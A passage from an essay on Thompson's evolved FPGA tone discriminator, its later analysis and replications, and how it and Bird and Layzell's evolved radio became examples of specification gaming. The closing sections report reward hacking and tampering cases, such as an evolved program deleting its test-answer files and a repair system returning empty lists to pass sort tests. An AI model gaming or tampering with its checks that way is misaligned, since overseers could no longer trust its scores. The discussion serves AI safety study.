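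The spoken commands are harder to trace. Davidson describes the demonstration as though he had seen it, and says that once the circuit could separate tones it was "fairly easy" to continue evolving it until it could separate the two words. Taubes calls this a follow-up experiment. Damn Interesting says it took "a few hundred more generations", a figure that neither magazine gives. None of them mentions a paper about it, and Thompson may never have published one. He probably did make such a circuit, but none of the accounts gives the number of people whose voices it could handle or how often it was wrong.

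Telling "stop" from "go" may also have been less like speech recognition than it seems. "Stop" begins with a hiss, which is mostly high frequencies, while most of the sound energy in "go" is at low ones. A circuit that already separated high tones from low ones would have needed less further evolution to tell the words apart. It might have responded to "sit" as it did to "stop", and to "no" as it did to "go".

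Damn Interesting ends with two worries about medical and flight control systems. The first is that a dormant "gene" might suddenly express itself and send the software on "an unpredictable rampage". A finished circuit doesn't keep mutating, but an untested condition can bring out new behaviour, as the cold laboratory did with Thompson's circuit. The second is that poorly defined criteria might lead a self-adapting system to explore dangerous options in pursuit of efficiency. This worry concerns what the fitness function rewards, and it is close to the lesson that writers on AI safety later drew.

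### A picture of tangled biology

The biologist PZ Myers quoted Damn Interesting's description of the circuit on his blog within days of its publication, in *Artificial evolution looks an awful lot like the natural kind* (2007). He compared the circuit to the networks that control development in living organisms, which also have odd feedback loops, depend on particular conditions and respond unpredictably when someone disconnects a piece. He took the circuit as evidence that evolution produces working complexity from random input, and used it to mock the intelligent design advocate Michael Behe.

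Myers relied on the claim that disabling any one of the five unconnected cells stopped the circuit. The top left cells in Thompson's paper, which mattered much more together than singly, are arguably a better analogy for genes. Geneticists often find that deleting one gene has little visible effect, but that deleting a second as well seriously harms the organism.

The exaggeration mattered more in the argument with Behe. He calls a system irreducibly complex if removing any one of its parts makes it effectively stop working, and he argues that evolution can't produce such systems. One of Myers's readers replied that Thompson's circuit was such a system, or at least contained one, and had plainly evolved. The whole circuit doesn't fit the definition, because it can lose some of its 32 cells and still work fairly well, though a smaller core might fit. Another reader objected that the experiment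 had a designer, since Thompson had set it up. Others answered, correctly, that he had chosen the test but hadn't designed the circuit. His choosing the test does make the experiment more like dog breeding than natural evolution.

*mSphere of Influence*, a 2023 essay by a biologist, discusses a different evolved circuit, which was meant to oscillate but instead picked up oscillations from a nearby computer. The biologist points out that when the engineers' usual tools failed, they began unplugging components to see what happened, much as biologists do. Thompson's clamping was a more systematic version of this approach.

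### Still unexplained in 2007

By 1999 Thompson had partly explained the circuit, but two years later Gilster wrote that "Thompson doesn't know how it works". Gilster also wrote that Thompson had spent the past four years on this research. Davidson had said in 1997 that the experiments began four years earlier, so Gilster's column may have been based on old articles. fm6's claim that Thompson couldn't explain *exactly* how the chip worked is easier to defend, but fm6 doesn't mention that Thompson could explain some of it. A Sussex student who had taken a course with Thompson mentioned his later papers in the thread and linked to one on evolving circuits that could withstand wide changes in temperature.

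Damn Interesting says that nobody had "the foggiest notion" how the circuit worked when the experiment ended, and doesn't mention the later analysis, which was by then eight years old. Myers repeats the mystery and doesn't mention the analysis either. One of his readers remembered that there had been further investigation, and thought it had shown the unconnected cells exploiting "quantum effects". Another supposed that the circuit would need an atom-by-atom copy of its original chip, but the nearly perfect circuit in the new region of Thompson's chip had already ruled that out.

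## Attempts to explain and repeat the circuit since 1998

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published an analysis of the circuit in *Communications of the ACM* in 1999. They explained much more of the circuit than most retellings suggest, though they couldn't say where its timing came from.

They wanted to know how the circuit worked and also whether it might go wrong by itself in long use. During evolution each candidate ran for only a few seconds at a time. Even a fairly simple circuit can behave well for a long period and then suddenly change, sometimes permanently, so a circuit could earn a perfect score and fail a week later.

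*The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes a test board that Layzell had built for future experiments. The board later became known for a circuit that acted as a radio. Thompson's circuit was on an FPGA, where instruments couldn't reach the individual parts, so Layzell and Thompson had to piece together indirect evidence.

### A timer with no moving parts

They first treated every cell as an ordinary logic gate, although they knew this description might be incomplete, and drew the circuit as a logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C. The diagram showed what should happen whenever the input was high.

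An AND gate outputs 0 if either input is 0, so a loop that passes through one is broken for as long as the gate's other input stays at 0. In Thompson's circuit, a high input sets off a chain of these gates that breaks every loop in parts A and B. All the gates in those parts should settle within 20 nanoseconds and keep their values until the input goes low. Part C is a separate loop that feeds the circuit's output back to itself, and it normally holds the output steady.

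Thompson and Layzell then noticed that the output changed only when the input fell from high to low, so they tried single pulses instead of continuous tones. A short pulse, like the 50-microsecond ones in the 10 kHz tone, sent the output high. More short pulses left it there, and one long pulse of about 500 microseconds sent it low again. The circuit responded to each pulse within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. The length of the gaps between pulses, which could be as short as 200 nanoseconds, had no effect.

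So the circuit was measuring the length of each high pulse, and it could do this with a single pulse, which evolution had never required. But according to the logic diagram, parts A and B did nothing after the first 20 nanoseconds of the pulse, and the output showed that part C was static too. During a 50-microsecond pulse, the circuit would therefore be static for 99.96% of the time it was supposed to be measuring.

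Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they checked it in several other ways.

| Method | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power measurement | Monitored the chip's power consumption, which rises when voltages inside it change | It fell to its idle level during the pulse |
| Internal probing | Connected internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time | Some connections disturbed or stopped the circuit, but they observed every loop at least once while it was working, and saw no activity during the pulse |
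| Glitch catcher | Designed a two-cell circuit by hand to detect pulses too brief to reach a pin | It detected nothing in any of the loops during the pulse |
| Simulation | Modelled the circuit in PSPICE, a circuit simulator, with many different delays and stray capacitances | The model settled within tens of nanoseconds, as expected, but never distinguished the pulses |
| Rebuilding | Built the circuit from separate chips, copying the way the FPGA makes its gates and the relative delays between them | It didn't work, and showed no activity during the pulse |

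The rebuilt version had the same logic and roughly the same relative delays as the original circuit, so the original circuit must have been using some property of the FPGA that the copy lacked. No signals were circulating during the pulse, so the checks also rule out the guess Thompson gave Davidson in 1997, that delayed copies of the signal were interfering with the original signal.

Thompson and Layzell also went back through the evolutionary run to find the first circuit that responded to frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate ancestor always oscillated at the slower speed. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed only details that the diagrams didn't show, such as where a cell took an input that its function ignored.

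### What the analysis explained

The final circuit still contained a version of this two-speed oscillation, which let Thompson and Layzell work out most of the sequence.

1. The input goes high. Parts A and B settle within 20 nanoseconds, while part C holds the previous answer.
2. During the pulse, something slow changes in the chip without any gate switching.
3. The input goes low, which frees the loops in part A to oscillate. How they start depends on the length of the pulse.
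4. Parts B and C use the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation to set the output.
5. Part C holds the output steady while the rest of the circuit goes on oscillating.

They understood the fourth and fifth steps well enough to reproduce them in simulation. These steps depend on exact delays in the connections from part A to the other two parts. The grey cells, which affected the circuit's behaviour although they were not connected to it, all lie on or next to those connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells in the real circuit. So these cells, the most famous part of the story, appear to fine-tune some sensitive delays. The analysis doesn't establish whether they do so through the power supply, through electromagnetic coupling or in some other way.

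The second step remained unexplained. Thompson and Layzell ruled out beats between fast oscillations, which had timed their group's earlier simulated oscillator, and glitches travelling around the loops. They also ruled out metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1, and the slow warming of the chip by its own activity. Their remaining guess was that some part of the chip with an unknown stray capacitance slowly gained or lost charge during the pulse.

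Thompson's temperature measurements from 1996 give this guess some support. A stray capacitance of, say, a tenth of a picofarad would need a resistance of more than a billion ohms to charge this slowly, which on a chip suggests current leaking through a transistor that is switched off. Such leakage roughly doubles with every 10 °C. Warming the chip by 12 °C moved the top of the circuit's unsteady range from about 4.5 kHz to a little over 10 kHz, and cooling it by 8 °C moved the bottom from about 1.6 kHz to about 1 kHz. Both shifts fit a process that doubles in speed every 10 to 12 °C, whereas ordinary gate delays would change by only a few percent. This is a rough calculation from a handful of readings, and it doesn't identify the part of the chip responsible.

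The analysis was most useful for judging the risk of long-term faults. Every time the input goes high, the circuit returns to the same settled state, apart from the answer held in part C. An odd oscillation can't build up over hours because the next pulse wipes it out less than a millisecond later. Thompson and Layzell concluded that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely, even though they didn't know what was doing the timing. Their argument covers only faults that come from the circuit's own dynamics, not those caused by ageing components or a cold room. The design also performed worse when they loaded it onto another chip of the same model.

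Sekanina (2005) argued in *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem* that people generally don't understand how or why an evolved system computes, even if it meets its specification, and so can't classify it as a computing mechanism. Thompson's circuit is hard to classify by this standard because it is partly understood. An engineer can explain how parts B and C reach their answer, and can give a good reason to trust the circuit over long periods, without knowing what physical quantity part A responds to.

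### Making a circuit work on every chip

In *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), Thompson returned to his plan to evolve circuits on several chips at once. He called his apparatus the Evolvatron. It exposed candidate circuits to a controlled range of conditions while they evolved, according to *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021).

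Thompson and Layzell (2000) described the next experiment in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*. It again used a region of 10 by 10 cells but added a clock. Each cell could be synchronised to the clock or not, according to Silva and Floriano's lecture slides about the experiment, *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*. Circuits could still evolve unclocked loops, but they no longer had to get all their timing from the silicon.

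Providing a clock was a considerable concession, because Thompson had left it out in 1996 to see whether evolution could produce a working circuit without one. Testing on several chips also prevents evolved circuits from relying on an effect found on only one chip, and it ties up equipment, because a laboratory with ten chips could otherwise run ten separate experiments.

Layzell suggested using Hillis's parasites to make circuits tolerate damage. Testing every possible fault in a large circuit would take too long, so a second population could evolve the most harmful faults. He reported in 1998 that this hadn't yet produced results in hardware. On Hillis's other ambition, he wrote that evolved hardware was "nowhere near producing its first aircraft control system".

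Engineers working on space missions considered letting the circuit change with its surroundings instead. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) described hardware that would redesign and reconfigure itself during operation, for missions at temperatures below −220 °C or above 470 °C. No single circuit would then have to work across the whole range. But the equipment that runs the evolution and measures the scores would also have to survive those temperatures or be protected from them, and each new circuit would go into service after only a short test.

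### The chip goes out of production

Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon after Thompson's experiment. The company had published what every configuration bit on these chips did, so a genetic algorithm could change one connection or one gate at a time. Whitley and colleagues explain that manufacturers later stopped publishing this information and began encrypting the configuration files, to cut costs and protect their customers' designs.

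The XC6216 had also been safe to fill with random bits. On some other FPGAs, a random configuration can connect two outputs to the same wire while one drives it high and the other low, and the resulting current may damage the chip. An experimenter who doesn't know what the bits mean can't easily filter out such configurations.

Researchers found ways around the problem, usually by giving up some of what had made Thompson's experiment unusual. Glette and Kaufmann's *Lookup Table Partial Reconfiguration for an Evolvable Hardware Classifier System* describes three. In the first, an engineer uses ordinary logic on the FPGA to build a virtual reconfigurable circuit, with its own simple settings for evolution to change. The second changes only selected regions of the chip, and the third changes only the small tables that define what its gates compute. All three still run candidates on real hardware,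 but a virtual circuit is built from parts already designed to behave digitally, so evolution has much less chance to exploit the physical properties of the silicon.

A few groups continued to alter configuration files directly. *Layered Approach To Intrinsic Evolvable Hardware Using Direct Bitstream Manipulation* describes a system that could make a mutation in 0.4 microseconds and test one input pattern in 5.6 milliseconds on the Virtex II Pro, a later Xilinx chip. Amateurs faced greater obstacles. In a forum thread called *FPGA for Evolvable Hardware Implementation*, someone who hoped to reproduce Thompson's tone experiment asked which chip to buy. A respondent said that changing a Xilinx chip while it was running required a paid licence, and recommended the Lattice iCE40 instead.

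The iCE40 is a small, cheap FPGA. Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser reverse-engineered its configuration format and presented the results at a hacker conference in Hamburg in 2015. They didn't do this with evolution in mind, but their work gave researchers a current chip on which the meaning of every configuration bit was known.

### Oscillators and tones on the iCE40

Whitley and colleagues repeated some of Thompson's early work on an iCE40. They evolved 96 cells in a 6 by 16 block, with no clock, and made the search smaller by letting each cell take signals from at most two of its eight neighbours. Loading a circuit took about 3.5 seconds.

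They first evolved circuits whose output voltage changed as much as possible from one sample to the next, mainly to show that the method worked at all. Then they tried Thompson's older task of making a slow oscillator from fast gates. They counted how many pulses the output produced in one second and scored the circuit by this formula:

fitness = 1 / | *f* − *n* |

Here *f* is the target frequency and *n* is the number of pulses counted. A circuit scores 1 if it misses by 1 pulse, 0.25 if it misses by 4, and 0.01 if it misses by 100. The best score reached 0.25 by about generation 70 and jumped to 1 about five generations later. The best circuit had gone from missing by 4 pulses a second to missing by 1, though on a graph this looks like a sudden breakthrough.

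The winning circuit's output stayed high except for dips at irregular intervals, and its frequency varied by up to 100 Hz either side of the target, so most engineers would not call it an oscillator. A circuit that varies this much will sometimes produce the right count by luck, and the algorithm ran many tests in which this could happen. Whitley and colleagues suggest that a one-second test may be too short to reward regularity. The formula also does not measure whether the pulses are evenly spaced.

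The circuit transferred to other chips far less well than Thompson's had transferred to another part of the same chip. Whitley and colleagues loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. It produced nothing on two of them and ran at about 30 kHz on the third. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. The circuit recovered once the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, it took several minutes to start working again.

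A hand-made oscillator on four of these chips ran at frequencies between 9.4 and 9.9 MHz, a spread of about 6%. Engineers normally allow for differences of this size without trouble, but evolution did not select for circuits that tolerate them, because every candidate was tested on the same chip. The same differences prevent researchers from speeding up an experiment by splitting a population across several chips, since a circuit's score depends partly on which chip it runs on.

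Whitley and colleagues were still working on the tone discriminator in 2021. The following year, in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) reported that they had mapped the structure of Thompson's chip onto an iCE40, repeated his experiment, and evolved a circuit that told the tones apart. Thompson's result therefore did not depend on a peculiarity of the discontinued chip model he used. This doesn't explain how his circuit kept time, because a circuit on a different chip could measure the pulses differently.

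Fritzsch and colleagues could also reconfigure the chip more than 130 times as often as earlier systems. Loading the 250,000 circuits of Thompson's run would take ten days at 3.5 seconds each, and a 130-fold improvement would cut that to about two hours. Playing the test tones would still take two weeks if each test lasted five seconds, as Thompson's did. Only shorter tests would save much more time, but they would be more likely to miss rare errors.

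Others have tried the task without a chip of logic gates. *Evolution in Materio* describes using evolution to find settings that make a physical material respond differently to tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz. Some attempts failed, but at least one produced a working discriminator. *BitstreamEvolution*, an open-source toolkit for evolving iCE40 circuits, now makes experiments like these much easier to start. Its built-in scores reward a chosen number of pulses, variation in the output, or a mixture of the two, so anyone who wants to evolve a tone discriminator has to add a score for it.

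### Why evolved hardware stayed marginal

By 2012 the trade press was treating evolvable hardware as a thing of the past. In *Whatever happened to evolvable hardware?*, Clarke (2012) recalled his excitement at reading about Thompson's work in the mid-1990s. Whitley and colleagues think the loss of the XC6200 explains much of the lack of follow-up work. They note that others have blamed the long time needed to test each circuit and the difficulty of evolving larger ones, but they object that nobody has shown this line of research to be a dead end.

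The missing chip is a good explanation for why the experiments stopped but a weaker one for why industry never adopted the method. Researchers have had a documented replacement since 2015, yet the main results on it so far repeat tasks from the 1990s. A manufacturer needs one design that works on every copy of a chip. Whitley and colleagues cite this need as the reason most researchers now evolve circuits in simulation, where the quirks of a particular chip don't exist.

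Evolving circuits this way also became less attractive. Thompson's circuit saved some cells, but it took weeks of testing and worked only in a narrow range of temperatures, and cells have since become very cheap. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, saw evolution as a way to reduce the work of human designers, who still had to do much of the design as circuits became more complex. Conventional design software met some of the same need by automating large parts of the work, and it kept the clocks and modules that make a circuit predictable.

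Evolving a circuit for one particular chip makes most sense when the problem is that chips differ. Whitley and colleagues cite 2006 work by Takahashi and others, who used a genetic algorithm to adjust the timing of clock signals in chips after manufacture. Each chip had slightly different errors, so each needed its own correction. People had designed the circuit in the ordinary way, and evolution set only the adjustments.

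Engineers have also used evolution in approximate computing, where they accept small errors in exchange for a smaller circuit or lower power consumption. *Evolutionary Algorithms in Approximate Computing* (2021) lists evolved adders, multipliers and image filters, most of them scored in simulation. In some projects, the program represented a circuit's logic exactly as a binary decision diagram, which makes it possible to calculate errors over all inputs without running them one by one. Engineers can then know the circuit's largest possible error even if nobody can explain its layout.

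Analogue circuits are harder to check in this way, but researchers still evolve them in simulation. *SPICEMixer* (2025) describes a genetic algorithm that cuts, combines and mutates the text files that describe circuits to a simulator. The algorithm produced standard logic cells and a small classifier whose answer is the output with the highest voltage. *Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs* (2026) adds language models to such a search. A circuit evolved in simulation can exploit only the physics that the simulator includes. Layzell warned in 1998 that simulators are least accurate when a circuit uses its components in unusual ways.

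Unclocked loops of gates may also be useful for reservoir computing, in which engineers leave a complicated network as it is and train only a simple set of weights that turns its activity into an answer. In *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits*, Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) start from FPGA networks that earlier researchers had wired at random, and use evolution to find better ones. Unlike Thompson's circuit, these networks don't have to produce a clean output themselves, because the trained weights produce it.

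## How the cases became examples of specification gaming, 2002 to 2026

Layzell used his evolvable motherboard to evolve oscillators, but some of the circuits turned out to relay radio signals from computers in the laboratory. He and Jon Bird, a researcher at the University of Sussex, described them in 2002 in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. The radio illustrates the later warning about search processes better than Hillis's networks or Thompson's circuit do.

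### An oscillator without a capacitor

An oscillator produces a regular, repeating signal. Engineers usually set its speed with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Slow oscillators need large capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip and expensive to add outside it. Thompson's circuit had apparently timed its pulses with some stray property of its chip. Layzell hoped evolution could do something similar, and tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator without capacitors.

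He plugged ten transistors into the board, where about 1,500 switches controlled the connections between them. A desktop computer could set all the switches in less than a millisecond. The genetic algorithm was ordinary and chose parents by rank, always keeping the best circuit.

Loops of logic gates oscillate readily, but a network of transistors does so only if the voltages inside it are right, which almost never happens by chance. Layzell confirmed this in preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation. To get evolution started, he decided to reward any strong output, even if it was just noise. His scoring rule was:

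fitness = *a* + *k* × (*f*₁ / *f*₂) × (*f*₀ − | *f*₀ − *f* |)

Here *a* is the average amplitude of the output, *f* is its average frequency and *f*₀ is the target of 25 kHz. The equipment took 20 frequency readings over 2 milliseconds, of which *f*₁ is the lowest and *f*₂ the highest. The ratio *f*₁/*f*₂ is 1 when the frequency is perfectly steady and smaller when it varies. The constant *k* comes from the device that converted frequency into voltage, which produced 3 volts at the target frequency.

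A steady signal at 25 kHz therefore earned 3 points for its frequency, and one at 20 kHz earned 2.4. If the amplitude was also in volts, an output of 50 millivolts added only 0.05 points. A very weak signal could score well as long as its frequency was about right and stayed steady for 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz.

A circuit got credit only for amplitude at 60 Hz or below, because British mains electricity alternates at 50 Hz and causes a hum in sensitive circuits, which Layzell didn't want to mistake for oscillation. So he had foreseen that a circuit might score by relaying a signal from outside, and had guarded against the source he had in mind.

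### Ten oscillators and an unknown number of radios

Layzell ran the algorithm 20 times. Ten runs produced an oscillator that came within 1% of the target frequency and had an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell describe these as the first oscillators evolved on real hardware that reached their target frequencies.

Some other circuits had high scores, but an oscilloscope showed that their outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. The signals were steady enough during a 2-millisecond test to score well, but were visibly unstable over longer periods.

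A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The circuits got both from parts of the board that Layzell had not meant to be components. The board's printed copper tracks served as the aerial, which led to a switch that was off and had a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed high when someone held a hand nearby, and fell if the person was earthed. Bird and Layzell took this to confirm the very high resistance.

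Bird and Layzell don't say how many circuits worked as radios. None of the ten successful oscillators could have been a radio, because the radios' outputs were too weak to qualify. If each radio was the best circuit of its run, there were at most ten. Bird and Layzell are also slightly tentative about the explanation. They write that "it seems" the circuits had amplified radio signals, and they don't report switching off the computers to see whether the output disappeared.

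Even some of the genuine oscillators depended on their surroundings. They stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They started again when reloaded, whether or not the iron was on, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope as a path to 0 volts, so they stopped working when someone unplugged it.

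Bird and Layzell couldn't explain exactly how the successful oscillators controlled their timing. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. They also simulated the circuit with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real one, but the simulated circuit didn't oscillate.

### A cheat or a new sense organ

Bird and Layzell were less interested in reporting a failure than in how living things acquire new senses. One bone, for example, was part of the gills in fish, later propped up the jaw, and became part of the middle ear in mammals. They thought a simulation could not reproduce this kind of change, because the programmer has to decide in advance which features of the environment can affect the simulated animal. On the motherboard, evolution had made an aerial from something nobody had designated as a sensor.

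They knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a sensor in this way. In 1958 Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician, put electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a current through it to grow thin threads of iron between them. Threads that carried no current tended to dissolve again. Pask rewarded useful growth with more current, and in about half a day he could train a dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, without anyone designing the threads in detail. Thompson's tone discriminator came nearly forty years later.

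In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), Bird, Layzell and colleagues recommended systems like these to artists who wanted to make interactive works that could surprise them. They accepted that circuits which exploit particular conditions often fail elsewhere. They wrote that constraining evolution would make the circuits more robust but would also remove the chance of getting new kinds of sensor.

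Graham-Rowe (2002) wrote in New Scientist, in *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, that the radio circuit "had cheated" by relaying oscillations generated elsewhere. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) also called it cheating and said that the circuit had "hacked the system". Both articles describe a single circuit, which Graham-Rowe presents as the clear winner after several thousand generations. The paper describes several circuits, none of which met Layzell's standard for success.

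Layzell told Salon that he had reacted with "a mixture of respect and humor", as people do when a child solves a common problem in an original way. Bird called the radio an "intuition pump", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a vivid thought experiment that shapes how people think about a problem. The radio became one, though most people who used it weren't thinking about the evolution of ears.

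Later accounts got some details wrong. Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) credits the experiment to a team from Duke University, perhaps because a Duke website hosts a copy of the paper.

### The radio in AI safety writing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide audience. He uses the radio and Thompson's circuit to show that a search can satisfy a formal criterion in a way its user never intended. He also repeats the estimate, found in Taubes, that a human version of Thompson's circuit would have been ten to a hundred times larger.

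Bostrom mentions the radio only in passing, but How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!*, a magazine article about the book, makes it the main example. The article warns that a superintelligence asked for an oscillator might turn the whole planet into one because people hadn't stated the objective clearly enough. The article also treats the radio as an early failure of containment, in which the search escaped "the boundaries of the simulation".

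Layzell tested every circuit on a physical board, so there was no simulation to escape from. He and Bird argued that a simulation would have made the result practically impossible. The board was unshielded in a room full of radio waves. The experiment is evidence of the danger of an unclear objective, but not of a failure of containment, which is a different danger.

The article quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, about the narrow range of human intelligence, not about the radio. It also quotes Kevin Kelly, who had predicted twenty years earlier that evolved flight software would work flawlessly. Kelly now called science fiction "a necessary method of anticipation".

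In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) use the radio as an example of reward hacking, which is broadly another name for specification gaming. They describe a circuit "tasked to keep time" that became a radio. They cite one of Thompson's papers alongside Bird and Layzell's but describe only the radio, so a reader could easily mistake the two experiments for one.

They also think such cases have general causes and are not just individual designers' mistakes. One cause they give is that designers can often measure only part of what they care about. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn its reward by closing its eyes. The same cause applies to the radio, because Layzell's equipment measured the frequency of the output but not its source.

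*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of surprising results from researchers in the field, including Thompson's circuit but not the radio. It has a section on misspecified fitness functions, which it connects with AI safety, but it places Thompson's circuit elsewhere, among solutions that were unexpected but valid.

They compare it with an evolved set of rules for a multiplexer, which forwards one of several input signals. The set seemed too small for the task, so the experimenters suspected a fault in the scoring. They tested every possible case, and the rules were right each time. The set could be so small because it relied on the order in which the software applied the rules, much as Thompson's circuit relied on the physics of its chip.

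Lehman and colleagues describe their collection as fact-checked and based on first-hand accounts, but Thompson isn't among the authors, and their version of his story has some familiar exaggerations. They say the circuit worked only at the laboratory's specific temperature, although it worked perfectly over a range of 10 °C. They also present electromagnetic coupling as fact, when Thompson had only suggested it.

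Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began a public list of specification gaming examples in 2018, drawing on several earlier collections. The list includes both the radio and Thompson's circuit. In their 2020 article, Krakovna and colleagues explain specification gaming mostly with other examples, including King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and whose food then turned to gold too.

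| Text | Case | What the case illustrates |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | The radio and Thompson's circuit | A search can meet a formal criterion in an unintended way |
| How We Get To Next | The radio | An unclear objective and a failure of containment |
| Amodei and colleagues | The radio | Reward hacking |
| Lehman and colleagues | Thompson's circuit | A valid solution that nobody expected |
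| Krakovna's list | The radio and Thompson's circuit | Specification gaming |
| Krakovna and colleagues | Mostly other examples, such as the Lego-stacking arm | Specification gaming |

Hillis's networks aren't in Krakovna's list or in the papers by Amodei and colleagues or Lehman and colleagues. Krakovna lists Thompson's circuit as specification gaming, but Lehman and colleagues treat it as a valid solution.

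### Could Hillis's score have been gamed?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking formally. It calls the score a proxy and compares it with the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

They show that this condition is very demanding. If a system can behave in any way at all, including choosing its actions at random, the condition holds only when the proxy ranks every way of behaving exactly as the designer would, or when either the proxy or the true reward is the same for every way of behaving. Almost any useful score could therefore be hacked in principle, so it is more useful to ask whether a particular search actually hacked its score.

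Hillis's score was hackable in this sense. One network might sort all ten test cases in the parasite beside it but only 60,000 of the 65,536 binary inputs. Another might fail one of the ten but sort 65,000 of the binary inputs. The first would score higher, though Hillis would presumably have preferred the second. His parasites made such an advantage short-lived, and a final test on every binary input would expose any remaining flaw, so a network that passes it does what he asked for.

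Hillis also benefited from using comparators, which can only rearrange values. Lehman and colleagues describe a less restricted case, in which researchers gave a faulty sorting program to GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolution. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which the tests counted as sorted.

One remedy that Amodei and colleagues propose for reward hacking resembles Hillis's parasites. They suggest making the reward function an agent that looks for situations the system rates highly but a person would rate poorly. They compare this with generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. Finding failures was easier in Hillis's case, because every test case had one right answer and nobody had to judge the results.

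Amodei and colleagues add that the checking agent would have to be more powerful than the one it checks. Work on co-evolution suggests that this could hinder training. Cartlidge and Bullock had pointed out that if the parasites beat every network, all the networks get the same score, which leaves no basis for selecting one over another.

### The shortcut and the final circuit

Thompson's experiment contained one clear case of specification gaming, the early circuits that copied their input. They earned points from a quirk of the measuring equipment and couldn't distinguish the tones. A circuit that barely distinguished them could have scored less than a copier, despite being closer to what Thompson wanted.

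Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop". Thompson's circuits had no inclinations, but their population also got stuck on copying.

The final circuit is a more doubtful example. It told the two tones apart, as Thompson wanted. He had left out the clock to see whether evolution could use the physics of the chip, so for him it was a success that the circuit did. The circuit made errors at temperatures outside those of the run, but Thompson had neither asked for it to work there nor included this in the score. A perfect score therefore did not show that the circuit would work at other temperatures, but the circuit had still solved the problem he set.

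Some other circuits from Thompson's laboratory are a better example of specification gaming. According to Taubes, they came to depend on the computer running the genetic algorithm. Thompson had deliberately let the circuits use the physics of the chip, but he presumably didn't want them to use the activity of a PC on the bench.

### Why the radio fits best

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, distinguishes reward hacking from negative side effects. Side effects are damage done while achieving the objective. In reward hacking, the search maximises the fitness function without achieving the objective. The radio is reward hacking by this definition, because Layzell wanted a circuit that generated a signal, and the evolved circuit would presumably have had nothing to amplify in a room without computers.

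The 60 Hz cutoff in the scoring rule makes the case stronger because it shows that Layzell didn't want to credit an outside signal. It's often hard to know afterwards what an experimenter intended, and people may decide that they never wanted a result only once they have seen it.

Part of the loophole was deliberate, however. Layzell knowingly rewarded noise because rewarding only oscillation gave evolution almost nothing to select. Thompson had made a similar compromise when he scored average voltages after a stricter test failed. Partial credit helps a search begin, but it can also reward a design that never gets any further.

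*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into reward gaming, where the reward function gives a high reward to behaviour nobody wants, and reward tampering, where the system interferes with the process that produces the reward. The radio is a case of gaming, because the equipment correctly measured the signal it received.

Lehman and colleagues describe tampering in another evolutionary program-repair experiment. The researchers had stored the correct outputs in text files, and one evolved program deleted those files. With the files missing, the test gave perfect scores to that program and all the others.

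Layzell could have closed the loophole with a test longer than 2 milliseconds, which would have penalised a fluctuating signal, or perhaps with a metal enclosure to keep the radio waves out. But like the 60 Hz cutoff, the enclosure would only have blocked a kind of signal that someone had already thought of. Lehman says researchers in evolutionary computation usually deal with reward hacking by revising the fitness function and trying again, and that in simulation this may require little more than time.

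A simulation would not have produced the radio unless the programmer had included radio waves, but simulations have loopholes of their own. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost immediately got nearly perfect scores. Lehman and colleagues explain that the software was producing forces too large for the simulator to store, so the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero. The landing then looked ideal, with no damage to the aircraft or the pilot, although forces that large would have been disastrous on a real carrier.

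### Requirements that nobody states

One objection is that anyone who orders a tone detector expects it to work on another chip and in a cold room, but doesn't say so because it seems obvious. On this view, a design that relies on physics its designer hasn't modelled breaks an unstated specification, even if the designer deliberately allowed it to use physics. That would justify including Thompson's circuit in Krakovna's list.

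Lehman and colleagues give examples that support this view. An evolved lens system was twice as good as the best designs from an earlier study and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Physicists who wanted a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms got one with all the atoms at the same point. In both cases the experts had left out a requirement because they hadn't imagined a solution might break it. Thompson's score didn't include temperature either.

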